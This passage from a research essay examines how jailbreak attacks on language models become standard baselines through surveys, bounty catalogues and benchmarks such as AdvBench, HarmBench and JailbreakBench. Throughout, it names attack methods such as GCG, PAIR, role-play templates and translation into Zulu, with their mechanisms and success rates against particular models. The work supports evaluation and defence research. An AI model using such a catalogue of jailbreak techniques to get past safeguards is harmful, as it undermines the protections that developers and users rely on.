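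The choices could then go into a model that estimates momentum and merit together. Suppose a defence paper picks one baseline from the attacks that were public when its authors ran their experiments:

P(paper picks attack *i*) = *k*ᵢ^α exp(β*s*ᵢ + γ*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *k*ⱼ^α exp(β*s*ⱼ + γ*z*ⱼ)

*k* is one plus the number of earlier uses, *s* is the attack's measured strength, and *z* stands for other features, such as its age, whether it has working code, how well known its authors are and what access it needs. A paper with several baselines counts as several picks, each of a different attack. The exponent α measures momentum. Past uses have no effect when α is zero, and the model is Pólya's urn when α is one and everything else is equal. *The Evolutions of the Rich get Richer and the Fit get Richer* (2017) describes the same kind of exponent for citations between researchers.

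Strength would be the hardest thing to measure. Published success rates come from different models, judges and numbers of attempts, so the researchers would have to rerun the attacks under equal conditions. They would also need to use models from before each attack became famous. Developers train their models against well-known attacks, so GCG may look weak today because it was popular. A comparison on current models would then wrongly suggest that earlier researchers had ignored strength when choosing attacks. The comparison should also include published success rates, because earlier researchers could only choose an attack for its strength if that strength had been reported.

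Even then, the estimate of α would probably be too high. If an attack has an advantage that the study doesn't measure, such as being easy to adapt, it will be used often both early and later, which looks just like momentum. A study can avoid this problem by looking at attacks that got a head start for reasons unrelated to merit.

HarmBench's release in February 2024 provides a cutoff that doesn't depend on merit, since an attack posted shortly afterwards missed the first version however good it was. A study of how inclusion affects citations should compare all the attacks posted shortly before the release with all those posted shortly after. If it compared only the attacks that HarmBench included, merit could affect the result again, because HarmBench's builders chose those attacks.

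If attacks become standard on merit, α should be close to zero and β clearly positive, and the groups on either side of the release should be used about equally a year or two later. If they become standard through momentum, α should be close to one, measured strength should add little, and the earlier group should keep its lead even over stronger attacks in the later group. The study should compare how fast attacks gain new uses relative to the uses they already have. Current totals would not settle the question, because an attack that is 20% more attractive can trail for thousands of uses even in a model where merit affects use.

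A high α would still not prove that researchers choose attacks badly, since they may repeat a baseline so that readers can compare results. Their stated reasons and the other attacks they choose would help distinguish this from mere copying. Researchers who want comparability can run GCG and add the strongest recent attack, while those who are copying will tend to reproduce the whole list.

The main obstacle may be the small number of attacks. The records that Iyer and colleagues released contain 68 claims of new attacks from the second half of 2023 and 101 from the first half of 2024, not all of them jailbreaks. Perhaps a few dozen jailbreaks fall on each side of HarmBench's release, and HarmBench included only a handful of them, so any effect on the group's average would be small and hard to detect. The researchers would probably have to pool the release dates of several benchmarks.

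## How surveys turn papers into categories

Researchers who need attacks for testing a defence can take them from a survey instead of reading hundreds of papers. Their options then depend on the survey writers' decisions about where to search, which papers to keep, how to group them and which attack to present as typical of each group. An attack's popularity can affect each of these decisions, even when nobody intends it to.

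### How popularity enters the selection

Peng, Chen and colleagues posted the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* in October 2024 and have since extended it to cover work up to 2026. They describe a fairly ordinary search of two large databases of engineering and computing papers, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library, along with arXiv and Google Scholar. Their search terms included "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "LLM safety". They gave priority to peer-reviewed papers, added "high-impact preprints", and selected studies for relevance, rigour and "citation impact".

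Selecting papers for citation impact makes popularity a direct factor in what a survey includes. Peng and colleagues give no cutoff, so it is hard to tell how much this criterion mattered, and they do include recent kinds of attack that have had little time to collect citations. But between two similar attacks, the criterion favours the one already cited more, and readers of the survey may then cite it again.

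For *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, Zhou, Sun and Meng (2026) ran keyword searches of arXiv and of leading conferences in security, language processing and machine learning. They then checked the reference lists of "foundational papers" and looked for later work that cited those papers. They do not list citations among their criteria.

Checking reference lists favours well-known attacks even though it is a sensible way to find papers. Suppose that a share *p* of the relevant papers cite a given attack, and that a survey's writers check the reference lists of *m* such papers. If each paper chooses its references independently, the chance of finding the attack is

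1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

Searching ten reference lists gives a 99% chance of finding an attack that 40% of papers cite, but an 18% chance of finding one that 2% cite. A keyword search can find the less-cited attack, but only if the search terms appear in its paper.

Zhou and colleagues kept only papers with a clear attack procedure, fully specified models and quantitative results, and they dropped minor variations on earlier attacks. These rules make the survey more reliable, but they also exclude jailbreaks that users share online without running an experiment. DAN is not among the survey's 43 methods. TAP is also missing, perhaps because it is so similar to PAIR, although the survey includes two methods that closely resemble GCG.

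*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes the three hand-written prompts with the most votes on a website that collected jailbreaks. Judging by their names, two of the three are versions of the same "developer mode" prompt, so choosing by votes made the selection somewhat less varied.

### Six ways to divide the field

The table compares these three surveys with one by Yi and colleagues, one by Hong and colleagues, and *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024). *JailbreakZoo* also covers vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A dash means the survey's abstract and introduction give no total.

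| Survey | Year | Attacks | Top-level categories | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | 2024 | – | Two, by access: white-box and black-box | No class for images or for long conversations |
| Jin and colleagues | 2024 | – | Two, by target: language models (five types) and vision-language models (three types) | No class for translation or for retraining the model |
| *JailbreakRadar* | 2025 | 17 | Six, by source of the prompt: human, obfuscation, heuristic, feedback, fine-tuning, generation settings | Images and gradual escalation |
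| Hong and colleagues | 2025 | – | Two, by access, then by technique | Images and other media |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | 43 | Two, by where the weakness arises: in training or while the model writes | Images, and prompts without experiments |
| Peng and colleagues | 2024, since updated | – | Six: human-crafted, optimization, model-exploiting, cross-modal and cross-lingual, agent-driven, reasoning-exploiting | Low-impact preprints |

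The totals in surveys also need careful reading. Zhou and colleagues count 43 methods from 36 papers because seven of the papers supply two entries each. For example, they list AdvPrompter, which trains a model to write jailbreaks, as two methods, one scored on a single attempt and the other on ten. Jin and colleagues mention seven types of jailbreak in their abstract, but their table of contents has eight.

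The surveys disagree partly because each needs to offer something new, and a new taxonomy is an obvious way to do that. Yi and colleagues, *JailbreakRadar* and Zhou and colleagues all call their taxonomies "novel". Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier surveys sorted attacks by how the attacker makes them and neglected why they work. That fairly describes most of the surveys in the table, but Hong and colleagues had already published a separate taxonomy of model weaknesses and described a 2023 survey by Shayegani and colleagues as "vulnerability-centric".

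Surveys that cite a taxonomy do not always adopt it unchanged. Peng and colleagues credit *JailbreakRadar* for their approach, but they merge its heuristic and feedback categories and add families for agents and for reasoning. The 2026 systematization by Xu, Hu and colleagues uses another scheme, with seven types.

The surveys agree much more about which attacks to include than about how to classify them. *JailbreakRadar*, Zhou and colleagues' survey and Peng and colleagues' survey all include GCG, PAIR and the genetic version of AutoDAN, but under headings that differ from survey to survey. Someone who reads several surveys may well learn which attacks are famous without learning how to classify them.

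### GCG and translation under different headings

GCG and translation attacks show how much an attack's position can change between surveys. For the surveys by Jin and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, the table lists the class whose definition GCG fits.

| Survey | GCG | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | White-box, gradient-based | Black-box, prompt rewriting |
| Jin and colleagues | Gradient-based | No class of its own |
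| *JailbreakRadar* | Feedback-based | Obfuscation-based |
| Hong and colleagues | White-box | Black-box, obfuscation and encoding |
| Zhou and colleagues | Prefix dependency | Out-of-distribution |
| Peng and colleagues | Optimization-based | Cross-modal and cross-lingual |

"Prefix dependency" is a model's tendency to continue in the direction its answer has already taken, without reconsidering. An "out-of-distribution" input is unlike most of the model's training data.

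GCG is prominent in almost every survey. Yi and colleagues call it a "pioneer", start their account of attacks with it, explain its steps and present several later attacks as improvements on it. Surveys are less consistent about where they place translation. Hong and colleagues make it one of four subclasses of obfuscation, next to typos and ciphers. Zhou and colleagues make it one of two kinds of out-of-distribution attack, but only three of their 43 methods carry that label. Peng and colleagues put it in a top-level family with attacks that use images.

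*JailbreakRadar* also measured both attacks, on models from 2024 and earlier. GCG needs a model's internals, so it has results only for five small open models. On those five, GCG succeeded on 57% of questions on average, and translation into Zulu succeeded on 13%. Zulu averaged 30% across all the models it was tested on, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where it reached 79% and 76% and GCG has no results.

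On one of the small models, Llama 3, translating the question into Zulu worked less often (14%) than simply asking it (39%). The model may have been bad at Zulu. If so, the result is weak evidence about translation into languages the model knows better, but the 17 attacks include no translation into any other language.

Grouping matters most when testers pick one attack from each category. *JailbreakRadar* puts GCG with PAIR and translation with encoding, so one pick per category covers only two of these four attacks. Zhou and colleagues separate GCG from PAIR but keep translation and encoding together, while Peng and colleagues keep GCG and PAIR together but separate translation from encoding. Testers who follow different surveys could therefore end up with different attacks. If they choose the best-known attack in each category, they will leave out the less familiar ones whichever survey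 they use.

### When a few attacks stand for a category

The three hand-written prompts in *JailbreakRadar* almost never worked on Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with success rates between 0% and 2%. They were the most popular prompts on a public website, so developers had the most reason to block them, and *JailbreakRadar* suggests that the models had learned to reject such fixed prompts. A new hand-written prompt might have done much better, so these results don't show that hand-written jailbreaks in general had stopped working on well-trained models.

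*JailbreakRadar* also advises researchers to give lower priority to heuristic attacks, which mutate existing jailbreak prompts or search at random for better ones. One of them, LAA, succeeded on every question against the model DeepSeek-V3, but a filter called PromptGuard could reduce its success rate to zero. The advice is reasonable for attacks that start from familiar prompts, as all three heuristic attacks in the study do. It is less convincing for the whole category, because a search starting from unfamiliar text might get past the same filter.

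Zhou and colleagues describe a related problem they call "paradigm inheritance". Later attacks often build on influential earlier ones, so a survey's entries are not independent of each other. This affects the survey's own statistics, including the correlations it reports between the weakness an attack exploits and the way the attacker works. One of the strongest, at 0.57, is between white-box attacks that exploit prefix dependency and the use of text that looks like nonsense.

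To check this result, they removed one method at a time, and the correlation stayed between 0.51 and 0.67. But removing GCG alone leaves the related methods Faster-GCG and AmpleGCG in the data. Removing all three from the survey's table lowers the correlation to 0.47. The pattern remains, but only three white-box prefix attacks then support it.

### What reviews do to the papers they cite

Surveys might also change how much attention attacks receive afterwards. The best large-scale evidence comes from other fields. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) studied 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. The only reviews they counted were articles in the Annual Reviews journals, which invite experts to summarise their fields. About 509,000 of the articles they studied were cited in at least one of these reviews.

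Their model predicts how many citations an article receives each year, leaving out citations from the reviews themselves. It takes account of the article's age, length, journal and subject. It also includes a measure of how often other authors had cited the article alongside papers that reviews covered, because reviews may pick articles that were about to gain or lose attention anyway. For an average article that *n* reviews have cited, the model multiplies later yearly citations by

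exp(−0.119 × log₂(1 + *n*))

After one review, this comes to 0.89, or 11% fewer citations a year. (McMahan and McFarland put the loss after a third review at about 30%, but the formula gives 21%.)

Most articles in the sample had never appeared in a review, which probably pulls this average towards zero. Among those that had, the median loss was nearly 40% for each review citation. About 30% of reviewed articles gained citations, and about one in eight of those that gained more than doubled their citations.

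McMahan and McFarland's explanation is that later authors cite the review instead of the papers in it, except for a few that come to represent the whole topic. To test this, they looked at which papers later authors cited together. They matched about 6,500 reviews with similar articles published elsewhere and compared the seven years before and after each one. After an Annual Review, separate clusters of research became looser and more of the literature connected through a few central papers. The papers most likely to become central were those that already linked several clusters.

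These shifts were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for the distance between papers and 0.07 for clustering. Before matching, the clustering effect looked three times as large, so much of the apparent change was probably the normal development of a young field. Reviews were more likely than other articles to cite their own authors' work, but this did not measurably help the cited papers become central.

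It is hard to say how far this applies to jailbreak surveys. Annual Reviews articles have unusual authority, while anyone can write a jailbreak survey. Some of the matched articles in the comparison group were ordinary reviews, so the network result partly measures what an Annual Review adds to an ordinary one. A typical jailbreak survey would belong in that comparison group. The database also leaves out conference proceedings, where much AI research appears. Citations to a typical article peaked about five years after publication, but GCG is less than four years old.

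An author can cite one survey in place of twenty attack papers, but an experiment needs particular attacks to use as baselines. If the same pattern holds for jailbreaks, surveys should reduce citations to most attacks while a few well-known examples continue to appear in experiments. GCG's hundreds of mentions fit this prediction. But HarmBench had adopted GCG before any of the six surveys in the tables came out in its current form, so surveys may have prolonged GCG's lead but did not create it.

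### From academic categories to practical catalogues

Security teams keep their own catalogues, with different rules for what gets in. One is the *Jailbreak Taxonomy* from 0DIN, a Mozilla bug bounty programme that pays people who report weaknesses in AI models. It takes its structure from *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025), an academic study of people who attack language models. An earlier version of the study (2023) reports 28 interviews and sorts the methods into five categories: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalizing and stratagems.

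0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy Reference Tool* divides categories into strategies, and strategies into techniques. For example, DAN is a technique within the role-playing strategy, which belongs to the fictionalizing category. Morse code comes under language, and gradual escalation under rhetoric. New attacks that use an unlisted code can be classified under "Other Encoding".

This taxonomy and the academic surveys leave out different things. Inie and colleagues define red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as a manual activity, so they did not study automated searches such as GCG and PAIR. Zhou and colleagues required experimental results, which excluded most of what Inie and colleagues' interviewees do.

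The bounty rules also reverse the effect of popularity by excluding well-known attacks. Under the October 2026 terms, 0DIN pays $500 to $15,000, and only for original, unpublished weaknesses that affect the latest generation of models. The 0DIN site index lists 31 disclosures, 29 of them jailbreaks, with names such as "Patent Litigation Framing" and "Amino Acid Encoding". None of them is GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR or TAP. But many of the names suggest familiar mechanisms, including encoding, escalation and role-play, so much of the novelty may lie in the details.

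A test built from 0DIN's public entries would still be too easy. 0DIN publishes a jailbreak only after it decides that the attack no longer has a material effect on mainstream models, so the public catalogue does not yet include the attacks that matter most to a defender.

0DIN maps its chatbot tests to two broader catalogues, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks prompt injection as the top risk in its 2025 list and treats jailbreaking as a form of it. ATLAS, from the US research non-profit MITRE, catalogues the steps attackers take against AI systems and includes jailbreaking as one technique among many. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, is more detailed and distinguishes optimization-based attacks, manual methods and automated red teaming, in which one model attacks another.

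These catalogues help an organisation check that it has not missed a whole kind of threat. They are much less useful for describing how thoroughly it tested for jailbreaks. A company that tried one role-play prompt and a company that tried forty different mechanisms could both report testing the same OWASP or ATLAS entry. MLCommons (2026) instead designed its taxonomy for a benchmark, and its tiers determine which attacks count towards reported results.

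### What surveys make possible

Surveys help researchers make sense of a growing literature. Even McMahan, whose research found that reviews reduce citations to most papers, wrote on the LSE Impact Blog that it is hard to imagine doing this without them. McMahan also warned that reviews can reinforce barriers to access in research, including those of gender and race, because people come to see a field the way a few authors do.

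A good taxonomy can also show what nobody has tried. Zhou and colleagues found that out-of-distribution attacks mostly rely on translation and code, and they identified specialist jargon and unusual notation as unexplored alternatives, a gap that individual papers would not have revealed. They could also classify iMIST, an attack published after they had finished collecting papers, and its features matched the correlations they had found. This is encouraging, but it is only one attack, which they chose themselves.

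Comparing surveys can also reveal gaps. Of the seven earlier works that Hong and colleagues compared with their own, only one treated the attacker's threat model as a separate dimension, and only one included an evaluation. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues argue in *Guarding the Guardrails* that existing defences rely on taxonomies that miss some attack strategies or sort by type of risk instead of technique. They ran a structured red-teaming challenge to learn more about the techniques, which is one way to find attacks not yet in the literature.

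A survey can show gaps only within its own scope, though. The surveys by Zhou and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues cover only text, so their taxonomies cannot show which mechanisms nobody has tried with images.

Language models can now write a plausible survey in minutes, which makes arXiv's restriction on unreviewed surveys easier to understand. No one seems to have counted how many jailbreak surveys are machine-written. Zhou and colleagues say they used Claude and Gemini only to polish their language. The main risk for coverage is that a model asked to list important jailbreaks will name the ones that appear most often in its training data, and will probably copy the categories of earlier surveys too. Even when given the papers, the language model that Iyer and colleagues used missed some of the lesser-known attacks.

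The model in the same project found more than a thousand distinct jailbreaks, compared with the 43 methods that Zhou and colleagues classified by hand. A survey that started from such a list could cover far more of the field than any of the six in the tables. Its writers would still need to check some papers by hand, because the attacks that the model misses are ones that people also tend to overlook.

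## How research benchmarks fixed the first attack lists

Adding an attack to a benchmark takes more work than covering it in one line of a survey, because somebody has to find working code, pay for the computing and check that the attack does roughly what its paper describes. Between July 2023 and March 2024, three teams did this work for AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Researchers still use many of the attacks and harmful requests those teams chose, although the models they tested are long obsolete.

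### AdvBench

Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in the same paper as GCG, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It contains targets for attacks but no attacks. The targets are 500 "harmful behaviours", which are instructions such as a request for help with a crime, and 500 "harmful strings", which are short passages of offensive or dangerous text. An attack succeeds on a string only if the model outputs that exact text, but it succeeds on a behaviour if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply.

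Zou and colleagues designed AdvBench to measure their own attack, GCG. They compared it with three earlier methods, PEZ, GBDA and AutoPrompt, which also use a model's gradients to search for a string of text. All four had white-box access to two small open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, and ran for 500 steps. The paper doesn't explain the choice of methods, but they were natural comparisons. GCG is a modified version of AutoPrompt that considers changes at every position in the string, while AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance. Against Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 56 of the first 100 behaviours, AutoPrompt on 45, and PEZ and GBDA on none.

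The team also tried strings that worked on open models on closed ones such as GPT-4, using 388 behaviours. They compared these strings only with asking directly and with telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". The paper mentions hand-written jailbreaks, but the team didn't test GCG against role-play prompts like DAN. The first attack list therefore had four entries that all worked in much the same way, which is rather narrow for a benchmark, though reasonable for a paper about a gradient attack.

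AdvBench's requests are less varied than their number suggests. When Mazeika and colleagues merged requests that meant the same thing, only 58 remained. One of the researchers also searched Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and found them for 10, so a model that answers those 10 gives an attacker little that a search engine would not.

### HarmBench

By early 2024, researchers had proposed so many attacks, and tested them in so many ways, that nobody could say which was best. Mazeika and colleagues found nine different test set-ups in ten papers. Even changing how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model generated could shift an attack's success rate by up to 30 percentage points under the simple scoring rules then in use.

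Their table of these papers also shows how widely researchers already used GCG. Six of the ten papers ran it, and five of those six introduced a different attack. PAIR appeared in three papers, GBDA in two and each of the other 15 methods in only one. HarmBench came out seven months after GCG, so it strengthened researchers' existing habit of running GCG.

Of HarmBench's 510 requests, 200 are ordinary ones modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition, 100 are for copyrighted text, 100 come with background material that makes the request more specific, and 110 include an image. The requests with background material were meant to be more useful to a real attacker. The Google test supported this, since none of the 20 sampled could be answered by searching.

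Of the 18 attack methods, 15 produce text prompts and three use images. The 15 include three versions of GCG and two of TAP. Seven of the text methods search for a string token by token, including all three that Zou and colleagues had used as comparisons. Some methods were weak: on the smaller Vicuna model, PEZ succeeded on 20% of the text requests, while asking directly succeeded on 24%. Weak methods are useful in a benchmark because they show how much better the others are, but including them means that strength alone did not decide the list.

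Mazeika and colleagues describe how each attack works without giving a reason for including it. They do explain why they left some out:

- Two methods required training a separate attacking model for every harmful request, which cost too much.
- The public code for ARCA, a method that searches for prompts automatically, gave poor results on anything but very short target texts.
- The developers of MasterKey, which trains a model to write jailbreaks, had not yet released all their code.
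- A method that has the model adopt a persona did not fit HarmBench's requests.

The obstacle for four of the five methods was therefore either the computation required or the code. PAP, which rewrites requests to be more persuasive, was included, but in a different version because its specially trained model was not public.

Translation and encoding do not come up in this explanation. One possible reason for the absence of translation is a scoring rule that required answers to be in English or easy for an English speaker to recognise as a success. An attack that got an answer in Zulu would have needed an extra step to translate it back. Mazeika and colleagues don't mention this as a reason, and it would not explain the absence of encoding.

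HarmBench allows white-box attacks, black-box attacks and prompts developed on other models. It does not give the attacks equal budgets. Some attacks, including PAIR and TAP, normally rely on closed models. To save money, the team ran them with Mixtral, an open model, and acknowledged that this could make them less effective.

The main comparison covers only defences built into the model, such as safety training. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that testing filters and other external defences properly requires attacks adapted to the particular defence, which a fixed list can't supply. They thought a fixed list could test safety training more easily.

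### JailbreakBench

Chao and colleagues fixed the requests, target models and judge, but did not standardise the attacks because they expected a good attacker to adapt to each defence. Anyone could submit prompts from any attack, with any level of access and no limit on computing or prompt length. However, attackers could not change the developer's standing instructions to the model or write the beginning of its answer. The leaderboard reported the number of queries where it could be counted.

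The benchmark has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories. The team wrote 55 of them and took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from the 2023 competition that later became part of HarmBench. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, so that a model can't do well by refusing everything.

To get the leaderboard started, the team ran four attacks. The results below are success rates on the 100 harmful requests.

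| Attack | Llama 2 | GPT-4 | Written by members of the JailbreakBench team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 3% | 4% | No |
| PAIR | 0% | 34% | Yes |
| AIM (hand-written template) | 0% | 0% | No |
| Random search | 90% | 78% | Yes |

The random-search attack starts from a hand-tuned prompt and keeps random changes that make the model more likely to comply. The 12-member JailbreakBench team included all six people who wrote the PAIR paper and all three who wrote the random-search paper. Two of HarmBench's 12 authors had worked on GCG, which is a weaker link of the same kind.

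Researchers have good reasons to include their own attacks, since they have the code and know how to run it. In this case, including their own also gave the benchmark its strongest attack by a wide margin. But random search's average of 25 queries on Llama 2 understates the total, because it leaves out the queries the team needed to tune the prompt and find a good starting point.

AIM was on the list because it was the most popular template on a website that collected jailbreaks. It worked on 90% of requests against Vicuna and on none against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had patched it because it was so popular.

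The collection stayed fairly narrow even though it was open to submissions. Chu and colleagues examined the repository of submitted prompts and answers and found 1,803 successful jailbreaks from five methods, the original four and one called DSN. Chao and colleagues had let researchers submit with a few lines of code, so the effort involved can't fully explain the narrow range. Perhaps most researchers were content to report results in their own papers.

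### Choosing attacks by popularity and code

Xu, Liu and colleagues said that they chose attacks that were popular and had public code, a criterion other teams mostly left unstated. They chose Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo as targets because security researchers already used them a lot. They left out GPT-4 because of cost, after preliminary tests on GPT-3.5 had needed 79,314 queries.

This is a sensible way to keep an experiment manageable. You can't easily test an attack without its code, and readers mostly want to know about attacks they have heard of. But the rule also reinforces its own choices. The nine attacks that Xu, Liu and colleagues tested gained new results and another public implementation, so the next team to use the same rule would find them more popular and more accessible. The study listed the other 12 attack papers in a table but didn't test their attacks.

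Chu and colleagues found that public code does not always run when they tested the benchmarks. A team with a deadline will be tempted to use whatever already works on its machines.

*EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into reusable parts to make more of them available. One part selects the most promising prompts, a second changes them, a third discards changes that are bound to fail, and a fourth judges the answers. A simple attack may need only some of these. A translation attack changes the language of the request and judges the reply, while TAP also selects promising prompts and discards any that have drifted off topic. Someone building a new attack can reuse the existing parts and write only what is different.

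The team ran 11 attacks against ten models. GCG averaged 47%, the third-lowest score. Translation averaged 76%, and two attacks that encode or encrypt the request averaged 80% and 74%. On GPT-4, these three attacks succeeded on 63% to 75% of requests, compared with 0% for GCG. Neither HarmBench nor JailbreakBench included any of the three among its initial attacks, and two of them had been public since 2023.

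These results are evidence against the idea that the early lists simply contained the strongest attacks, but they are not conclusive. Each attack kept the settings from its own paper, so budgets differed, and scores for translation depend heavily on the judge. The ranking also varied by model. On the smaller Llama 2 model, translation succeeded on 2% of requests and GCG on 46%.

### How often each attack appears

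The table below compares six works that ran jailbreak attacks: the AdvBench paper, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, two other comparisons from 2024, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026). The sample is small and deliberately chosen, and it includes the 2026 study to see which attacks have lasted. The sample leaves out PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for testing AI systems. The table covers text attacks, counts different versions of an attack as one, and shows only attacks that at least two of the works ran.

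| Attack | AdvBench paper | HarmBench | Xu, Liu and colleagues | EasyJailbreak | JailbreakBench | Nguyen and colleagues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| PAIR | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | 4 |
| Hand-written templates | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | 3 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | 3 |
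| TAP | – | Yes | Yes | Code only | – | – | 2 |
| GPTFuzzer (mutated templates) | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | 2 |
| Jailbroken (encodings and other tricks) | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | 2 |
| PAP (persuasion) | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | 2 |
| In-context attack (harmful examples) | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | 2 |
| Translation | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | 2 |
| AutoPrompt | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | 2 |
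| PEZ | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| GBDA | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | 2 |

Nine other attacks, including random search, appear once each. Crescendo, the best-known gradual-escalation attack, appears in none of the six, although it was too recent for most of them to include. The row for hand-written templates makes them look more standardized than they are, because the three works used different prompts.

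GCG is in all six works, and PAIR is in all five that came out after it did. TAP is in only two, although it averaged 45% in HarmBench and PAIR averaged 41%, so strength does not explain why PAIR was included more often. TAP came out two months after PAIR and extends it, so a team with a limited budget might reasonably run only one of them. The JailbreakBench team also wrote PAIR, which gave them an obvious reason to choose it.

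But early inclusion evidently can't keep a very weak attack in use. PEZ and GBDA had public code and appeared in both the AdvBench paper and HarmBench, but the later works dropped them. AutoPrompt did much better in HarmBench but also disappeared, probably because GCG is a direct improvement on it. These outcomes roughly match the urn model with merit, in which a head start protects an attack from slightly better rivals but not from much better ones.

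Random search is the best case for testing this further. It easily beat GCG and PAIR by JailbreakBench's own measures, but it came out in April 2024, too late for most of the works in the table to use. Nguyen and colleagues could have used it, but all eight of their attacks date from 2023 or January 2024. They were studying how researchers measure success, and familiar attacks suit that purpose well, so this one omission is weak evidence about the field.

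### Fifty requests still in use in 2026

In October 2023, the PAIR paper selected 50 AdvBench requests for its experiments. Two months later, the TAP paper used the same 50 requests and the same scoring method. Nguyen and colleagues used the subset again in 2026, explaining that it removes duplicates and near-duplicates.

That was a good reason to make the subset. If AdvBench has only about 58 distinct behaviours, 50 well-chosen requests keep most of its variety and take a tenth as much compute to run. But removing duplicates can't add anything missing from AdvBench, such as requests that depend on a document or an image. It also doesn't filter out requests that a search engine could answer.

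Fifty requests are also too few for fine comparisons. Each one is worth two percentage points. If an attack's true success rate is 50%, and the requests are treated as a random sample, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 points in either direction. A difference of five or ten points between two attacks could easily come down to which requests were in the set.

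The early target models also remain in use. Two of the three models in the 2026 study are the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2, the same sizes that Zou and colleagues attacked in July 2023. The third, Qwen3, is newer.

AdvBench's influence extends beyond this subset. JailbreakBench and Xu, Liu and colleagues both took some of their requests from it, and HarmBench modelled its ordinary requests on it. The EasyJailbreak team used AdvBench because many of the papers behind its 11 attacks had done so. Each choice made new results easier to compare with old ones, which gave the next team the same reason to use AdvBench.

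### The case for a fixed list

Without a fixed list, people who propose a defence can test it only against attacks it stops. They may do this without meaning to, because they know best the attacks they had in mind when designing it. A shared list removes that choice. It also lets researchers run the same attacks against many models. Mazeika and colleagues did this and found that no attack in their tests worked on every model and no model resisted every attack.

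Chao and colleagues emphasise reproducibility. Many papers withheld their prompts or code, or tested commercial models that the developer could change at any time. JailbreakBench therefore stores the prompts, the model's answers and the settings used, so that other people can check a result without running the attack again. Chao and colleagues also chose an open model as the judge because a company might alter or withdraw a closed one.

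*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still accepts this argument. It presents HarmBench as an answer to fragmented and inconsistent testing, and praises its clear threat model and reproducible scoring.

Benchmarks that test the same named attack can still report very different results. GCG's reported success rate against the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was 56% in the AdvBench paper, 46% in EasyJailbreak, 34.5% on HarmBench's ordinary requests and 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute JailbreakBench's lower figures for GCG mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. A reader who knew only that each team had tested GCG on Llama 2 could not tell whether the attack was a serious threat.

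Budgets for the same attack vary just as much between studies. GCG ran for 500 steps in the AdvBench paper and in JailbreakBench, but for 250 in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. PAIR could try up to 90 prompts per request in JailbreakBench but only nine in the 2026 study. Xu, Liu and colleagues limited attacks that generate prompts to 75 iterations, but allowed GCG 500 on Llama 2, where it rarely succeeded with fewer. The exception was fair to GCG but gave it a better chance than the other attacks.

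To be useful for comparison, a list therefore has to fix the settings, requests and judge as well as the attacks. It also needs occasional updates, or it will only measure progress against old threats. Updating it used to take a lot of work because someone had to read each new paper and write or repair the code.

### Turning papers into code with Jailbreak Foundry

*Jailbreak Foundry* describes a system by Fang, Zheng and colleagues that hands most of this work to language models. It takes an attack paper, along with the original code if there is any, and produces a program that runs in a shared test framework:

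1. A planning model reads the paper and writes a specification of the attack, including its steps, prompts and settings.
2. A coding model turns the specification into a program and tests that it runs.
3. An auditing model compares the program with the specification line by line and sends back a list of errors. The coder then revises the program, up to a set number of times.
4. The system runs the attack under conditions as close as possible to those in the paper, and compares the two success rates.
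5. If the new rate is more than ten points too low, another AI agent looks for the cause and gets one chance to fix it.

The team rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with the help of official code and eight from the papers alone. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average. The shared framework already handles tasks such as sending prompts and recording answers, so on average only 17.5% of an attack's code had to be written specifically for it.

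The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This average is small because rates that were too high offset rates that were too low. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 5.7 points, and individual gaps ranged from 16 points too low to 20 too high. Step 5 pushes the 0.26-point average up, since the system revises only attacks that underperform and keeps a revision only if it does at least as well as the previous version. Even so, a typical gap of about six points is small compared with the differences between GCG's results in different benchmarks.

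Missing code should now be much less of an obstacle. MasterKey's unfinished code kept it out of HarmBench in 2024, but a system like this could at least try to rebuild it from the paper. Fang and colleagues used models from late 2025, and newer ones can probably do better. At 28 minutes each, rebuilding the roughly one thousand distinct jailbreaks that Iyer and colleagues found in the literature would take only about 20 days of machine time.

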